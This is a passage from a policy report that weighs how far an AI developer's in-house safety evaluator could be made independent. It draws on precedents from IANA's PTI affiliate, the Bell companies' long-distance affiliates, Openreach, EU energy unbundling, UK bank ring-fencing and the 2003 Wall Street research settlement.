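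In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up this role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took it over. Without NTIA, ICANN would have supervised its own IANA department. The groups concerned with domain names therefore proposed moving the department's staff, data and know-how into an affiliate, which ICANN would hire under contract. The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group's *Proposal to Transition the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority* (2015) argued that this would keep the overseer independent of the contractor and leave the same team in place. The affiliate, PTI, took over on 1 October 2016, when, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016), the government's role ended.

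### How much control ICANN kept

A nonprofit has no shareholders, but in California it can have members with similar powers. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN must always be PTI's only member, and it elects PTI's directors. Some directors come from ICANN and some from the wider internet community, according to IANA's *Governance*.

ICANN also provides PTI's money, staff and equipment under their *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016). PTI cannot charge anyone for its work on names without ICANN's written consent, and any fee must reflect PTI's costs. PTI also needs ICANN's approval to replace its general manager, its head of security or the officer who handles conflicts of interest. ICANN owns the intellectual property that PTI creates under the contract. The two organisations had the same address, including the suite number, when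 they signed the contract.

PTI is therefore much less independent of its parent than the hypothetical AI affiliate in the previous section. Its main protection is a set of limits on what ICANN can change. The Empowered Community, a body through which ICANN's stakeholder groups can overrule ICANN's board, must approve any change to PTI's articles of incorporation. It can also block ICANN from selling, merging or closing PTI, and from changing the balance between independent directors and employees on PTI's board. PTI must keep serving a domain operator even while ICANN is in a contract dispute with that operator, so ICANN cannot use the root zone as a bargaining tool.

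The three customer groups have different legal positions. For names, ICANN hires PTI, and the customers are not parties to the contract. It expressly gives no rights to third parties, so a domain operator with a grievance has to rely mostly on procedures in ICANN's bylaws. For numbers and protocol parameters, the customers have agreements with ICANN, which subcontracts the work to PTI. If these customers left, they would be replacing ICANN, and PTI would lose the work as a result.

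### How domain operators could replace PTI

The route for names begins with routine monitoring and ends, in theory, with a new operator:

1. The Customer Standing Committee checks PTI's performance against agreed service levels, using regular reports from PTI. It has two members from operators of generic domains such as .com and two from operators of country domains such as .uk. PTI and several other groups can send non-member liaisons.
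2. An operator with a complaint takes it to PTI's staff, then to its managers, and then to ICANN's ombudsman. It can also ask for mediation, with ICANN paying the mediator. If the committee decides that a problem is persistent or systemic, PTI has to follow a set of remedial procedures that the two have agreed.
3. If the remedies fail, the committee refers the problem to two councils, one for country domains and one for generic domains. The councils consult ICANN's other groups and can then start a special review, for which each needs a supermajority (two-thirds, in the case of the country-domain council, unless its own rules set another figure). The review team has twelve voting members, five of them from the domain operators.
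4. The review team can recommend a separation working group. Both councils have to approve this by supermajority, ICANN's board has to agree, and the Empowered Community must not reject the decision.
5. The working group, made up almost entirely of new people, decides how to solve the problem. It can propose a tender, a sale or reorganisation of PTI, or no action at all. PTI may bid in a tender. The group's proposal to hold one needs the same approvals as in step 4, and so does its choice of winner.
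6. ICANN signs a contract with the new operator on substantially the terms that the working group recommended. It pays for the change and cannot raise the domain operators' fees to cover the cost of the transition. PTI has to help its successor, following a transition plan that it must keep up to date.

Replacing PTI through a special review and a tender would require both councils to reach a supermajority four times and ICANN's board to approve three times. The regular reviews that ICANN holds about every five years offer a shortcut, because they can also recommend a separation working group.

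The board's role is awkward because ICANN controls the company that customers would be trying to replace. ICANN's bylaws partly address this by requiring a vote of two-thirds of the board to reject a separation proposal. After a rejection, the Empowered Community's administrators can require ICANN to hold a public forum. The board then decides again, and can still reject the proposal.

The domain operators also share their power with people who are not PTI's direct customers. The council for generic domains includes registrars (the companies that sell domain names), other businesses and non-commercial users. This slows things down, but it is meant to stop a few large domain operators from threatening to replace PTI unless it favours them over everyone else who relies on the root zone.

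ICANN must follow the process too. It can end or decline to renew its contract with PTI only after an approved recommendation from one of these reviews or working groups. Otherwise, the contract renews automatically every five years. A developer that could dismiss its evaluator at will would, in this respect, have much more power over the evaluator than ICANN has over PTI.

### Numbers and protocol parameters

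The customers for the numbering service are the five regional registries, which distribute internet addresses in Africa, the Asia-Pacific, Europe and its neighbours, Latin America, and North America. They pay ICANN $650,000 a year under the *Service Level Agreement for the IANA Numbering Services* from their joint body, the Number Resource Organization (NRO).

The agreement sets deadlines that are easy to check. ICANN must acknowledge a registry's request within two business days. If it accepts the request, it must update the list within four business days of the acknowledgement, or of receiving any further information it requested. If it has not fulfilled the request within ten business days, it must explain why in writing and copy the other registries. If a valid request is still unfulfilled after 30 business days, the registries can begin to treat the delay as a failure to perform.

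The registries can then leave in one of two ways. The simpler is to let the agreement expire at the end of its five-year term, which they can do by giving at least twelve months' notice, without proving any fault. To leave earlier, they must first spend up to 60 days trying to settle the dispute by discussion, then go to mediation, which can take another 60 days once there is a mediator. If mediation fails, three arbitrators, each living in a different registry's region, decide whether ICANN has materially failed. If they decide it has, ICANN gets 30 days to fix the failure. The registries can then terminate immediately if they judge that ICANN has not fixed it.

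The registries can use these rights only if all five agree, so any one of them can keep ICANN in place. Once they agree, they can choose a successor without a vote of ICANN's board or anyone else's permission. They can name one as soon as they give notice or begin arbitration, and ICANN then has 90 days to produce a detailed handover plan. It must also help with the handover for up to 90 days after the agreement ends.

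The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is responsible for protocol parameters. Its agreement with ICANN is a memorandum from 2000, RFC 2860, which either side can cancel with six months' notice. A supplementary agreement, updated every year, sets the service levels. Of the three groups, the IETF can leave most easily, because it needs neither a finding of fault nor the consent of other customers.

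Both groups also tried to ensure that a new operator could take over in practice. The IETF asked ICANN to acknowledge that the IETF's registries are in the public domain. The NRO's agreement has similar terms for data on numbers, and requires ICANN to supply that data in a format others can use. The numbers community also wanted someone other than the operator to hold the IANA trademarks and the iana.org domain, and suggested the IETF Trust, which holds intellectual property for the IETF. ICANN now licenses the IANA intellectual property for names from that trust. A successor could therefore keep using the IANA name and the existing records.

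### The record since 2016

PTI's service to the domain operators has had two regular reviews. The draft report of the second, ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), was published on 7 March 2025 and found PTI reliable and efficient, with no areas of deficient performance. No complaint had ever reached the ombudsman. Several apparent breaches of PTI's service levels turned out to depend on a customer's own systems or processes, so they were not breaches.

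The draft makes four recommendations. Two would tidy up the contract's references to DNSSEC, a system that protects domain-name data from forgery, and another would change the timing of future reviews. In the remaining one, the team asks ICANN to publish the contract in its amended form, because the team had spent time on problems that earlier amendments had already solved. If the reviewers had trouble telling what the current contract said, an ordinary customer would probably have more.

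The review was less thorough than its conclusions might suggest. The bylaws required the team to compare PTI's performance with the previous review period, but it made no comparison. It reasoned that nothing the first review recommended was likely to have affected the figures. The team relied on PTI's monthly reports, its online dashboard and discussions with customers, and did not calculate an overall success rate. There is little reason to doubt its finding, since domain operators would notice bad service, but the draft does not show whether PTI had become faster or slower.

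On 3 May 2026, ICANN's board approved amendments to the bylaws on these reviews and the Customer Standing Committee, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026). The amendments also needed the Empowered Community's approval. The Address Supporting Organization, which represents the numbers community in that body, announced its support on 8 July.

The change to review timing follows the 2025 draft's recommendation. Under the old rule, a new review had to begin within five years of the start of the last one. The review team proposed counting from the last team's final report instead, to allow time to see whether earlier changes had worked. Reviews take about 12 to 18 months, so the gap between one start and the next could grow from five years to around six and a half. The longer gap is sensible if PTI continues to do well, but it would also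 give domain operators fewer chances to use the shortcut to separation.

No group seems to have come close to leaving. The 2025 draft records no action by the Empowered Community on separation, and no performance problem that could have led to such action. The regional registries still use their June 2016 agreement, with one amendment from November 2024, according to NRO's *IANA Numbering Service Level Agreement*. IANA says PTI still maintains the IETF's registries.

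### Is the threat real?

A defender of the arrangement could say that PTI performs well because its customers can leave. The coordination group that assembled the 2015 proposal similarly wrote that accountability would rest mostly on each community's right to choose a new operator. The threat to leave would be credible because a successor could get the data and the name, and for domain names ICANN would have to pay for the move. PTI's managers know this, and may fix small problems before anyone considers replacing PTI.

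However, the service was already good before PTI existed. The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group reported in 2015 that all three communities were satisfied with ICANN's IANA department. The new separation process for names cannot have caused that earlier good service, but ICANN could also have lost the work at that time, because NTIA could give the contract to somebody else. The IETF's right to cancel is older still. Somebody has been able to replace the operator throughout this period, so the record does not show how the same staff would behave if nobody could. They might do just as well, out of professional pride or because the work is fairly routine.

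Arguably, the threat of replacement became weaker in 2016. Before then, one customer could decide whether the contract continued. That decision now belongs to a chain of councils, boards and working groups, which BTW Media's *The IANA stewardship transition and the vanishing counterparty* calls "real but distributed". For domain names, replacing PTI would take two to three years if a special review took 12 to 18 months, like the regular ones, and the working group and tender together took as long again. The process has no fast track, and the contract does not give the operators a step-in right. In an emergency, they would have to rely on a continuity plan that PTI and ICANN wrote themselves.

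Such a slow process would be nearly useless against a sudden failure, but it could deter PTI from letting its service get worse over several years. The domain operators may also benefit from the other groups' stronger rights. PTI's contract for names and ICANN's agreement on numbers both require equal priority for the IANA functions. If the service declined for everyone, the IETF could give six months' notice to leave while the domain operators were still waiting for a special review. The IETF's departure would damage ICANN's reputation and probably push the other groups to act.

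The right to replace PTI looks like a credible last resort for numbers and protocol parameters, and a weaker one for names. Day to day, the monitoring seems to matter more. PTI has to report its performance regularly to customers who understand the job, and it would have good reason to avoid an embarrassing report even if no one could replace it. PTI has not had a serious and lasting failure, which would be a better test of the replacement right.

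### Why the same right would be harder to use in AI

PTI's customers were organised long before it existed. The numbers community needs five organisations to agree, and the IETF can act alone. Even the domain operators, who are much more numerous, already had councils, voting rules and regular meetings. The businesses, insurers and public bodies that rely on AI safety evaluations have no equivalent. Someone would have to decide who counted as a customer, bring the customers together and pay for experts who can judge an evaluator's work.

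PTI's customers can also tell when it makes a mistake. For example, when the operator of a country's domain moves to new servers and asks PTI to update the root zone, it knows what it asked for and when, and can check the public root zone to see whether the change has appeared. PTI's monthly audit report also lists each request and its status. When an evaluator passes a dangerous AI model, there is no comparable record that would reveal the mistake.

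| | Late root zone change | Missed hazard in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The operator that asked for the change | Perhaps nobody, until someone exploits the flaw |
| When | Usually within days | Months or years later, if ever |
| Evidence of a mistake | A dated request and a public file | Test results that experts may interpret differently |
| Who is harmed | The operator and users of its domain | Possibly people with no link to the developer or evaluator |
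| What can fix it | Making the change | Restricting or withdrawing the model, which may come too late |

It can be hard to say who is at fault even for the root zone, as the apparent breaches in the 2025 review show, but the reviewers could settle those cases by checking what had happened to each request. After an attack involving an AI model, investigators would have to work out how much the model contributed and then whether a competent evaluator would have found the danger with the time and access available. A customer who never sees a failure has no reason to complain, and the steps that lead to PTI's replacement all start with somebody noticing a problem.

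Some of an evaluator's work would be as easy to monitor as PTI's. Customers could check whether it ran the tests it had promised, met its deadlines and disclosed limits on its access, and they could replace it if it kept failing to. But an evaluator could do all this and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. A domain operator, by contrast, has nearly everything it wants from PTI once it gets the right change on time.

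ICANN's interests also differ from an AI developer's. Its bylaws bar it from competing with the domain and address registries that its policies affect, and it gains nothing when PTI handles a request badly, whereas an AI developer could gain a great deal from a lenient evaluator. PTI's structure was meant to separate ICANN's oversight from the daily work, and nobody has tested whether it would also protect an affiliate from a parent that wanted a particular answer.

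A new AI evaluator would also depend on the developer for access. A successor to PTI would need the registry data, much of which is public, and the cooperation of a few organisations with an interest in keeping the internet running. Customers could vote to appoint a new AI evaluator, but that evaluator could do little unless the developer had already agreed to give any replacement the same access as its predecessor.

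## What has separation achieved in telecoms, energy and banking?

An affiliate can treat outsiders fairly while its parent still owns it, at least where a regulator can measure the affiliate's conduct. Britain's telephone network is an example, as, less clearly, are long-distance calls in the United States. In European energy, the evidence for separating ownership as well is mixed. UK banks separated for a different reason, to stop losses in one part of a group from reaching another. Regulators oversaw all of these separations, whereas PTI's customers do much of the monitoring themselves.

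### The Bell companies' long-distance affiliates

The regional Bell companies, created by the 1984 break-up of AT&T's telephone monopoly, owned most of the local telephone lines in the United States. In 1996 Congress set conditions under which they could also sell long-distance calls to their local customers. Long-distance rivals such as AT&T and MCI had to use the Bells' lines to reach those customers. A Bell could therefore connect its own long-distance business faster or more cheaply than a rival's. It could also shift some of its long-distance costs on to customers for local service, who had little choice of supplier.

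Congress responded with legal separation. Section 272 of the Communications Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Separate affiliate; safeguards*, made the Bells sell long-distance service through an affiliate that had to:

- keep its own books and have its own officers, directors and employees
- borrow without giving the lender any claim on the Bell's assets
- deal with the Bell at arm's length, with every transaction in writing and open to public inspection.

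The Bell could not favour the affiliate over other companies, and had to fill a rival's requests for local service as quickly as its own. The Act also required the affiliate to "operate independently", but did not define the phrase. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, interpreted it to mean that the Bell and its affiliate could not jointly own switching and transmission equipment, or install, run or repair each other's.

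Every two years, each Bell had to hire and pay an independent auditor to check whether it was following these rules. Being paid by the company gave the auditor a reason to be lenient, but the FCC and state regulators could read the auditor's working papers, and the results were public.

Auditors had completed five of these audits by March 2004, covering three of the Bells. According to the FCC's *Section 272(b)(1)'s "Operate Independently" Requirement for Section 272 Affiliates* (2004), they found some breaches but generally no systemic or significant problems that called for enforcement. The exception was a 2003 case in which the FCC proposed to fine Verizon $283,800 over how it had accounted for dealings between its New York local company and its long-distance affiliates. The case ended in a consent decree, a negotiated settlement that the FCC (2004) adopted the following year.

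The audits may have found little partly because the oversight was weak. Two FCC commissioners supported the proposed fine but wrote that the agency had "fallen short of its statutory duties" on these affiliates (*Joint Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein*, 2003). Verizon also asked the FCC to keep some of the audit's performance data confidential, including how much network access its affiliates and other companies had bought (FCC, 2003). Rivals could have used those figures to look for favouritism.

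The separation rules lapsed in each state three years after a Bell got permission to sell long-distance service there, unless the FCC extended them. Some Bells kept their separate affiliates because combining the businesses would have brought stricter price regulation. In 2007 the FCC let AT&T (formerly SBC, a Bell that had bought AT&T and taken its name), Qwest and Verizon combine them without the stricter regulation. In its order, summarised in the Federal Register (2007), the FCC still assumed that these companies could use their local lines to raise rivals' costs. But it thought it could control this more cheaply with accounting rules and quarterly figures on how each company handled orders, installations and repairs for itself and for competitors.

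The FCC therefore gave up separation while the conflict of interest was still there, because it could measure the behaviour it was worried about.

### BT and Openreach

BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, owns the lines into most of the country's homes. It sells broadband over them and rents them to competitors, so it has had a reason to give those competitors worse service. In 2005 BT accepted functional separation. It put the lines under a new division, Openreach, which had to supply competitors on the same terms as BT's own retail business.

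Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, decided in 2016 that the 2005 rules were not enough. Ofcom (2021) later explained that Openreach needed greater independence so that it could operate in the interests of all its customers. The 2005 rules dealt mainly with everyday supply. BT's managers still controlled Openreach's budget and its plans for new lines, and could set both to suit BT's retail business without breaking a rule on equal treatment. An AI developer could similarly answer every request from its evaluator but refuse to fund the research most likely to embarrass the developer.

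In March 2017 BT agreed to the legal separation of Openreach. Ofcom's *Our latest report on Openreach's independence* describes Openreach as a separate company with its own board, staff, management and strategy, and a duty to serve all its customers equally. BT still owns it. Ofcom did not release BT from the 2005 undertakings until BT had finished transferring staff in the autumn of 2018.

A dedicated unit at Ofcom monitors the arrangement. According to Ofcom's *The Openreach Monitoring Unit*, the unit's checks include whether Openreach favours BT's brands. The unit has asked Openreach's customers about their dealings with it, including whether they felt it listened and how it handled their confidential information. BT and Openreach also have their own monitoring offices, which report breaches to Ofcom.

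Ofcom's findings on Openreach's independence from BT have become more favourable. In its collected notices, *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017), Ofcom reported "real progress" in 2019 but said there was more to do, and by 2021 it described Openreach as strategically and operationally independent of BT. Ofcom's *Openreach monitoring report* (2023) linked occasional breaches to staff changes and new systems. In September 2025 Ofcom again reported few breaches and said it had opened no new formal investigations.

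The number of reported breaches depends partly on how honest and careful the two companies' own monitoring offices are. But competitors also watch Openreach closely, and Ofcom looked into their complaints about its conduct and did not find enough evidence to open an investigation. This makes the record more convincing than self-reporting alone would be.

Separation's effect on the public is harder to judge. Full-fibre broadband, which uses optical cable all the way to the home, reached 78% of UK homes by March 2026, up from 6% in 2018, according to Sharecast News (2026). But Ofcom also introduced rules in 2021 to encourage investment by Openreach and its rivals, and several smaller companies built their own networks. Separation may have helped, but it is unclear from these figures by how much. Ofcom has extended its oversight of Openreach for another five years, so it evidently thinks the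 company still needs supervision.

### Europe's energy networks

Companies that generated electricity in Europe often owned the high-voltage lines that their competitors needed. By 2007 the EU required a legally separate company to run the lines, but the same group could still own both that company and the power plants. According to De Vries, De Joode and Hakvoort, a European Commission inquiry that year found that such groups could discriminate against competitors who wanted to use their lines. It also found that they had too little incentive to build new lines, because these might let in more competitors.

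The Commission wanted full ownership separation or, failing that, independent operators. After resistance from France, Germany and several other countries, the EU's 2009 directives on electricity and gas allowed three models:

- Under ownership unbundling, no company can control both a transmission network and a business that produces or supplies energy.
- An independent system operator runs the network and plans investment, while the energy group keeps ownership of the lines.
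- An independent transmission operator owns and runs the network as an affiliate of the energy group.

The third model is the closest to an AI developer's affiliate, and the directives set unusually detailed rules for it. The affiliate must employ its own staff, not borrow them from the rest of the group. It cannot share offices, computer systems or an auditor with the group, and its branding must not confuse customers about which company they are dealing with.

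Its managers cannot hold shares in the group's other businesses or receive pay that depends on their results. Most of them must have had no job or business relationship with those businesses for three years before appointment, and they must wait at least four years after leaving before joining one. The national regulator can object when the affiliate appoints or dismisses a manager.

The parent still has a say, through a supervisory body, over the affiliate's annual budget, borrowing and dividends, but not over its daily operations or ten-year network plan. If the affiliate fails to make a planned investment for reasons within its control, the regulator can force it to invest or invite others to do so. A compliance officer, whose appointment the regulator must approve, can attend the affiliate's meetings, enter its offices without notice and report directly to the regulator. National regulators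 must certify each operator. The Council of European Energy Regulators' *Status Review on the implementation of TSO unbundling* examined how operators had handled branding, staff, financial resources and compliance officers.

Researchers have mostly compared broader forms of separation, and their results conflict. Before the 2009 directives, the Cambridge economist Michael Pollitt found the case studies in favour of ownership separation compelling, but he considered the statistical evidence weak because there were few studies and countries had often introduced several reforms at once. If a country separates its network and also lets customers choose their supplier, it is hard to tell which change lowered prices.

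Gugler, Schmitt and Rammerstorfer (2013) compared countries in *Ownership Unbundling and Investment in Electricity Markets* and found that ownership separation reduced total investment, while wholesale markets and free choice of supplier increased it. The Commission had expected separation to encourage investment. But lower investment is not always a loss, since a group that owns the whole supply chain might build more than customers need.

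The economists Thomas-Olivier Léautier and Véronique Thelen studied congestion, which occurs when power lines cannot carry all the electricity people want to send. According to Knowledge Problem's *What Institutional Framework for Electric Power Transmission?*, they found that congestion eased where an independent company both owned and ran the network and had strong incentives to expand it, as in England and Wales. The US model, in which an independent operator runs lines that other companies own, seemed to do worse. Its operators can identify where the system needs a new line, but the owners may prefer not to build it.

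The evidence for ownership separation is weaker for local distribution networks. New Zealand required it from 1998 and the Netherlands from 2009, with no apparent improvement in retail competition or network quality. None of this evidence isolates the effect of the 2009 safeguards for affiliates, so it cannot show whether the rules on staff, pay and compliance officers are enough.

### Ring-fencing in UK banks

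UK ring-fencing guards against a different danger, that losses from trading and investment banking will threaten the deposits and payments households and small businesses rely on, as they did in the 2007–08 financial crisis. Since January 2019, the largest UK banks have had to keep their retail business in a legally separate company that could carry on if the rest of the group failed. Five banking groups have such a company, including Barclays and HSBC. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises them.

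An independent panel under Sir Keith Skeoch reviewed the system in 2022. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) reports that the panel found the major retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. But in its own report, *Ringfencing and proprietary trading regime* (2022), the panel also found the rules rigid and expected their benefits to shrink as other ways of handling a failing bank improved.

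The government now plans to relax some of the ring-fencing rules but not others. In 2026 it rejected a proposal to let money move more freely between the ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group, because each would come to depend on the other's finances. It was more willing to let them share staff and computer systems. The PRA said in May that it would consult on allowing this, and HM Treasury's *Ring-Fencing Consultation* (2026) records that the PRA has since proposed deleting its rules against shared services.

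Ring-fencing provides little evidence about whether an affiliate's judgement would be honest, because a retail bank can be safe from its parent's losses and still do whatever its parent asks. An AI evaluator would still need some protection of this kind, because otherwise it could not keep testing models already in use if the developer ran out of money.

### What separation costs

When the FCC considered lifting its ban on shared installation and repairs in 2004, the Bells estimated that lifting it would save each of them between $2 million and $46 million a year. They had an incentive to exaggerate, and AT&T, then a competitor, argued that they had too little evidence and that some of the costs came from their own choice of company structure. The FCC accepted that the savings would be substantial and lifted the ban, but kept its ban on joint ownership of equipment.

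Separation required the Bells to employ duplicate staff. The FCC concluded in 2007 that it had also prevented them from combining services in ways their competitors could, and from responding quickly to changes in the market.

Energy companies can lose similar savings. *Vertical Disintegration in the European Electricity Sector* calls them "lost synergies" and argues that more competition in generation should at least make up for them. *Vertical separation of the energy distribution industry*, by the Dutch economic policy institute CPB, considered whether local energy networks should move from legal to ownership separation. It counted the lost savings, one-off transaction costs and a risk of less investment in power stations among the costs. An affiliate avoids some of these costs because nobody has to sell it.

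Large telephone companies could hire a second set of managers and technicians, but evaluators are scarce, so an AI developer would have to divide them between the affiliate and its own testing. The two teams might build similar tests and pay twice for the computing power to run them. This would be less wasteful than duplicating a billing department, because the second team might notice what the first had missed.

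Losing coordination could do more harm. Evaluators need to ask engineers why a result looks odd, sometimes several times a day, and engineers need to hear quickly about flaws they could fix. A rule that put every exchange in a public document, as section 272 did for transactions, would slow these conversations and discourage frank answers. A more sensible rule would have the two sides publish their agreements on money, staff and computing power, and keep their technical conversations in private records that an outside monitor could inspect.

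### What an AI evaluator could borrow

The affiliate described earlier already had its own staff and limits on shares, bonuses and job moves. The other industries suggest some further rules:

| Source | Existing rule | Version for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Section 272 | A Bell could not serve its affiliate faster than rivals | The developer gives outside evaluators the same access as its affiliate, just as quickly |
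| Section 272 | Regulators could read the auditor's working papers | A public body can read the records behind any check on the affiliate |
| Openreach | The parent and the affiliate each record and report breaches | Both companies record attempts to influence a finding |
| EU transmission operators | A compliance officer can enter without notice and report to the regulator | A monitor whom the developer cannot dismiss has the same powers |
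| EU transmission operators | Managers wait at least four years before joining the parent's other businesses | A long wait applies to the affiliate's leaders, with a shorter one for junior staff |
| UK ring-fencing | The retail bank can survive the failure of its group | A reserve pays for continued testing if the developer fails |

The rule on equal access may be the most useful of these. If outside evaluators could see the same systems as the affiliate, they could check its work and would be better prepared to replace it. A monitor could also compare how quickly the developer answered the affiliate and the outside evaluators. The developer would probably object on security grounds, with some reason, so it might have to limit this access to a few approved evaluators.

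The information barriers would need more adjustment. Energy rules stop a network affiliate from passing competitors' confidential data to its parent's sales staff. An AI evaluator needs a great deal of confidential information from its parent, so the barrier should mainly restrict what the evaluator sends back. The evaluator should be able to read the developer's internal messages about a model, but the managers planning the launch should not see its draft conclusions or know which tests it will run next. The barrier could not be complete, because engineers would need to hear about a serious flaw immediately. Copying the EU's ban on shared computer systems would remove much of the access to internal information that makes an affiliated evaluator attractive.

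All of these cases have an outside monitor, and that is the feature that carries over most easily to AI. The monitor would need technical staff, a budget that did not come from the developer, and the power to impose changes. Openreach's separation became stricter because Ofcom could press BT to accept more. If an AI developer set up an affiliate voluntarily, there might be nobody who could press it to go further when the first arrangement proved too weak.

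### A service and a judgement

Openreach and the Bells supplied services that a regulator could measure. Ofcom's *Volume 5 quality of service* keeps minimum standards for some of Openreach's older broadband lines and requires the company to report its performance by region. If Openreach repaired BT's lines faster than a competitor's, the regulator could see this in the figures even if every manager involved denied favouritism. Energy regulators can also measure things such as requests for a connection or investments that the operator has failed to make.

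The quality of an evaluator's opinion is much harder to measure, since an evaluator can run every promised test on time and still be wrong about a model. A low number of breaches would therefore be weaker evidence of good work at an AI affiliate than it is at Openreach. The FCC replaced separation with performance figures, but a government could not safely do the same for evaluators unless it had a good measure of how often they were wrong.

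An AI evaluator's favouritism would also be easier to hide than a network company's. A network company usually has to do something to harm a competitor, such as delaying a repair, and the competitor has the engineers and the financial motive to complain. An evaluator could favour its parent by accepting a weak explanation for a worrying result, which would not break rules on transactions or office space.

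Openreach also has customers other than BT and earns money when it serves them well, whereas an AI developer's evaluation affiliate would have only its owner as a client.

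## What happened when firms separated the people who judge from the people who sell?

Barriers between the people who judge and the people who sell can make a firm's judgements less biased. The best evidence comes from Wall Street, where analysts' bias towards their employers' clients fell sharply at banks that regulators had punished, but persisted at banks that only had to follow milder rules. The evidence from auditing, stock exchanges, electricity markets and aviation is more limited. It shows how an organisation can put pressure on the people who judge it, but rarely whether their judgements improved once the pressure eased.

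### Wall Street's analysts

An investment bank earns fees by helping companies sell shares or buy other companies. It also employs research analysts, who tell investors whether to buy those companies' shares. If an analyst rates a company's shares "sell", the bank can lose that company as a client.

In the late 1990s, the bankers who earned the fees had a lot of influence over the analysts. Regulators later alleged that bankers assessed analysts' performance, helped decide which companies the analysts covered and implicitly promised clients favourable research, according to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, found private emails in which analysts disparaged shares they had praised in public.

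In April 2003, ten firms, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, reached what became known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement with Spitzer, the SEC and other regulators. Two more joined in 2004. The first ten paid about $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. They also accepted a set of barriers, which SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists:

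- Budget: senior managers set the research budget without input from the bankers, and without regard to specific banking revenues.
- Pay: analysts' pay could not depend on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions of them.
- Coverage: bankers had no say in which companies analysts covered, and analysts could not help to win banking business.
- Contact: the two departments worked in separate premises, with firewalls that blocked most communication between them.
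- Track record: each firm published its analysts' past ratings and price targets.

This was functional separation. The analysts still worked for the bank, which could promote or dismiss them.

The settlement also gave investors a second opinion. For five years, each bank had to pay at least three independent research firms to supply reports to its customers. A consultant from outside the bank had the final say on which firms to use, so the bank could not reward a firm for favourable reports.

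Customers made limited use of the independent research. Institutional Investor's *Settling for Nothing*, published about two years into the settlement, cites a survey in which six in ten of the banks' clients said they received research from their brokers. Of those, 62% used the independent reports, or a little over a third of all the clients surveyed. Clients also had no easy way to tell whether the independent reports were any good, because only the banks' own analysts had to publish their past ratings.

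The consultants could replace a research firm quickly. Lehman Brothers' consultant used Jaywalk, a service that continually scored about 200 research firms, largely on how their recommendations had performed. In the first year he changed the firm covering a third of Lehman's stocks. But Jaywalk may have been rewarding luck, because some of the track records covered a year or less. Michael Mayhew, who assessed research firms for investors, told Institutional Investor that one or two years of data was not enough to pick good research. The duty to supply independent research expired for most of the banks in July 2009.

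### Did the ratings get better?

Analysts became less enthusiastic, but the change began well before the new rules. According to a study that GAO reviewed, they had at one point issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell". The ratio began to fall in mid-2000, as the dot-com bubble burst, and was 3 to 1 by June 2003. A fairer test of the rules is whether analysts whose banks did business with a company rated it more generously than other analysts did.

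*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compares analysts' recommendations before and after September 2002, when the first reforms were taking effect. Before the reforms, analysts at banks that had recently sold a company's shares were more likely than others to recommend buying them. Afterwards this difference largely disappeared, but these analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. Many brokers also went from five rating grades to three. "Buy" ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, the recommendations became less informative.

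*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises a later study that Larocque co-wrote. The study followed analysts from 1998 to 2009 and counted more kinds of banking business as a conflict, including bond sales and advice on mergers. It compared each rating with the median rating for the same company. Before 2003, analysts at both the twelve banks in the settlement and other banks favoured their banks' clients. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks and had disappeared there by the end of the period, but it remained strong at the other banks.

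From 2002, industry rules also barred bankers at the other banks from supervising analysts or approving research reports, and barred pay linked to specific banking deals. Larocque and her colleagues conclude that these rules largely failed at the other large banks, and that the punished banks changed because biased research had become more costly for them. That is plausible, but the punished banks also had stricter barriers and had to publish their track records, and the study cannot show how much each factor contributed. It does suggest that banning the most obvious kinds of influence achieves little by itself.

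The bias that remained at the punished banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while their replacements showed none. An AI developer that moved its existing evaluation team into an affiliate might have the same problem, because evaluators who had learned which findings caused trouble would still remember after the move. Hiring some staff from elsewhere might help more than adding another clause to the affiliate's charter.

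Reducing bias did not clearly improve analysis. One study in GAO's review found that earnings forecasts by investment banks' analysts had become less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, while another found that forecasts in general had become less over-optimistic. Staff at one investment firm told GAO that research was more independent but not necessarily better. Institutional Investor reported that big firms had cut their research budgets and the number of companies they covered. An AI evaluator could become harder to influence but lose the money or contacts it needs to find problems.

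The barriers themselves seem to have worked fairly well. GAO reports that inspectors examined the settlement firms 36 times between 2005 and 2010 and found deficiencies in eight of those examinations, mostly over disclosure. One firm admitted that its firewall had failed to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers for almost nine months. An investor group pointed out to GAO that nobody could stop analysts and bankers from talking outside the office. Analysts' pay could also depend on the whole firm's profits, including those from banking.

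### What still binds the banks

Very little of the 2003 settlement is still in force. A court removed some terms in 2010, mainly where comparable industry rules existed. In 2025 the banks asked to end the rest, and that December the SEC agreed to do so for every firm still covered (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). A federal judge granted the request in Morgan Stanley's case on 16 December (NYU SEED, 2025).

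The banks now follow Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator. The rule dates from 2015 and applies to all brokers. The law firm Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) describes it as more principles-based, meaning that it gives firms more freedom to decide how to manage a conflict. The rule may soon become lighter, because FINRA (2026) plans to streamline its research rules.

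The banks argued that they no longer needed the old restrictions. They may be right, since a study found that the bias had disappeared at their firms by 2009. But the study covers years when the restrictions were in force, so it cannot show what analysts will do without them.

### Auditors who also sell advice

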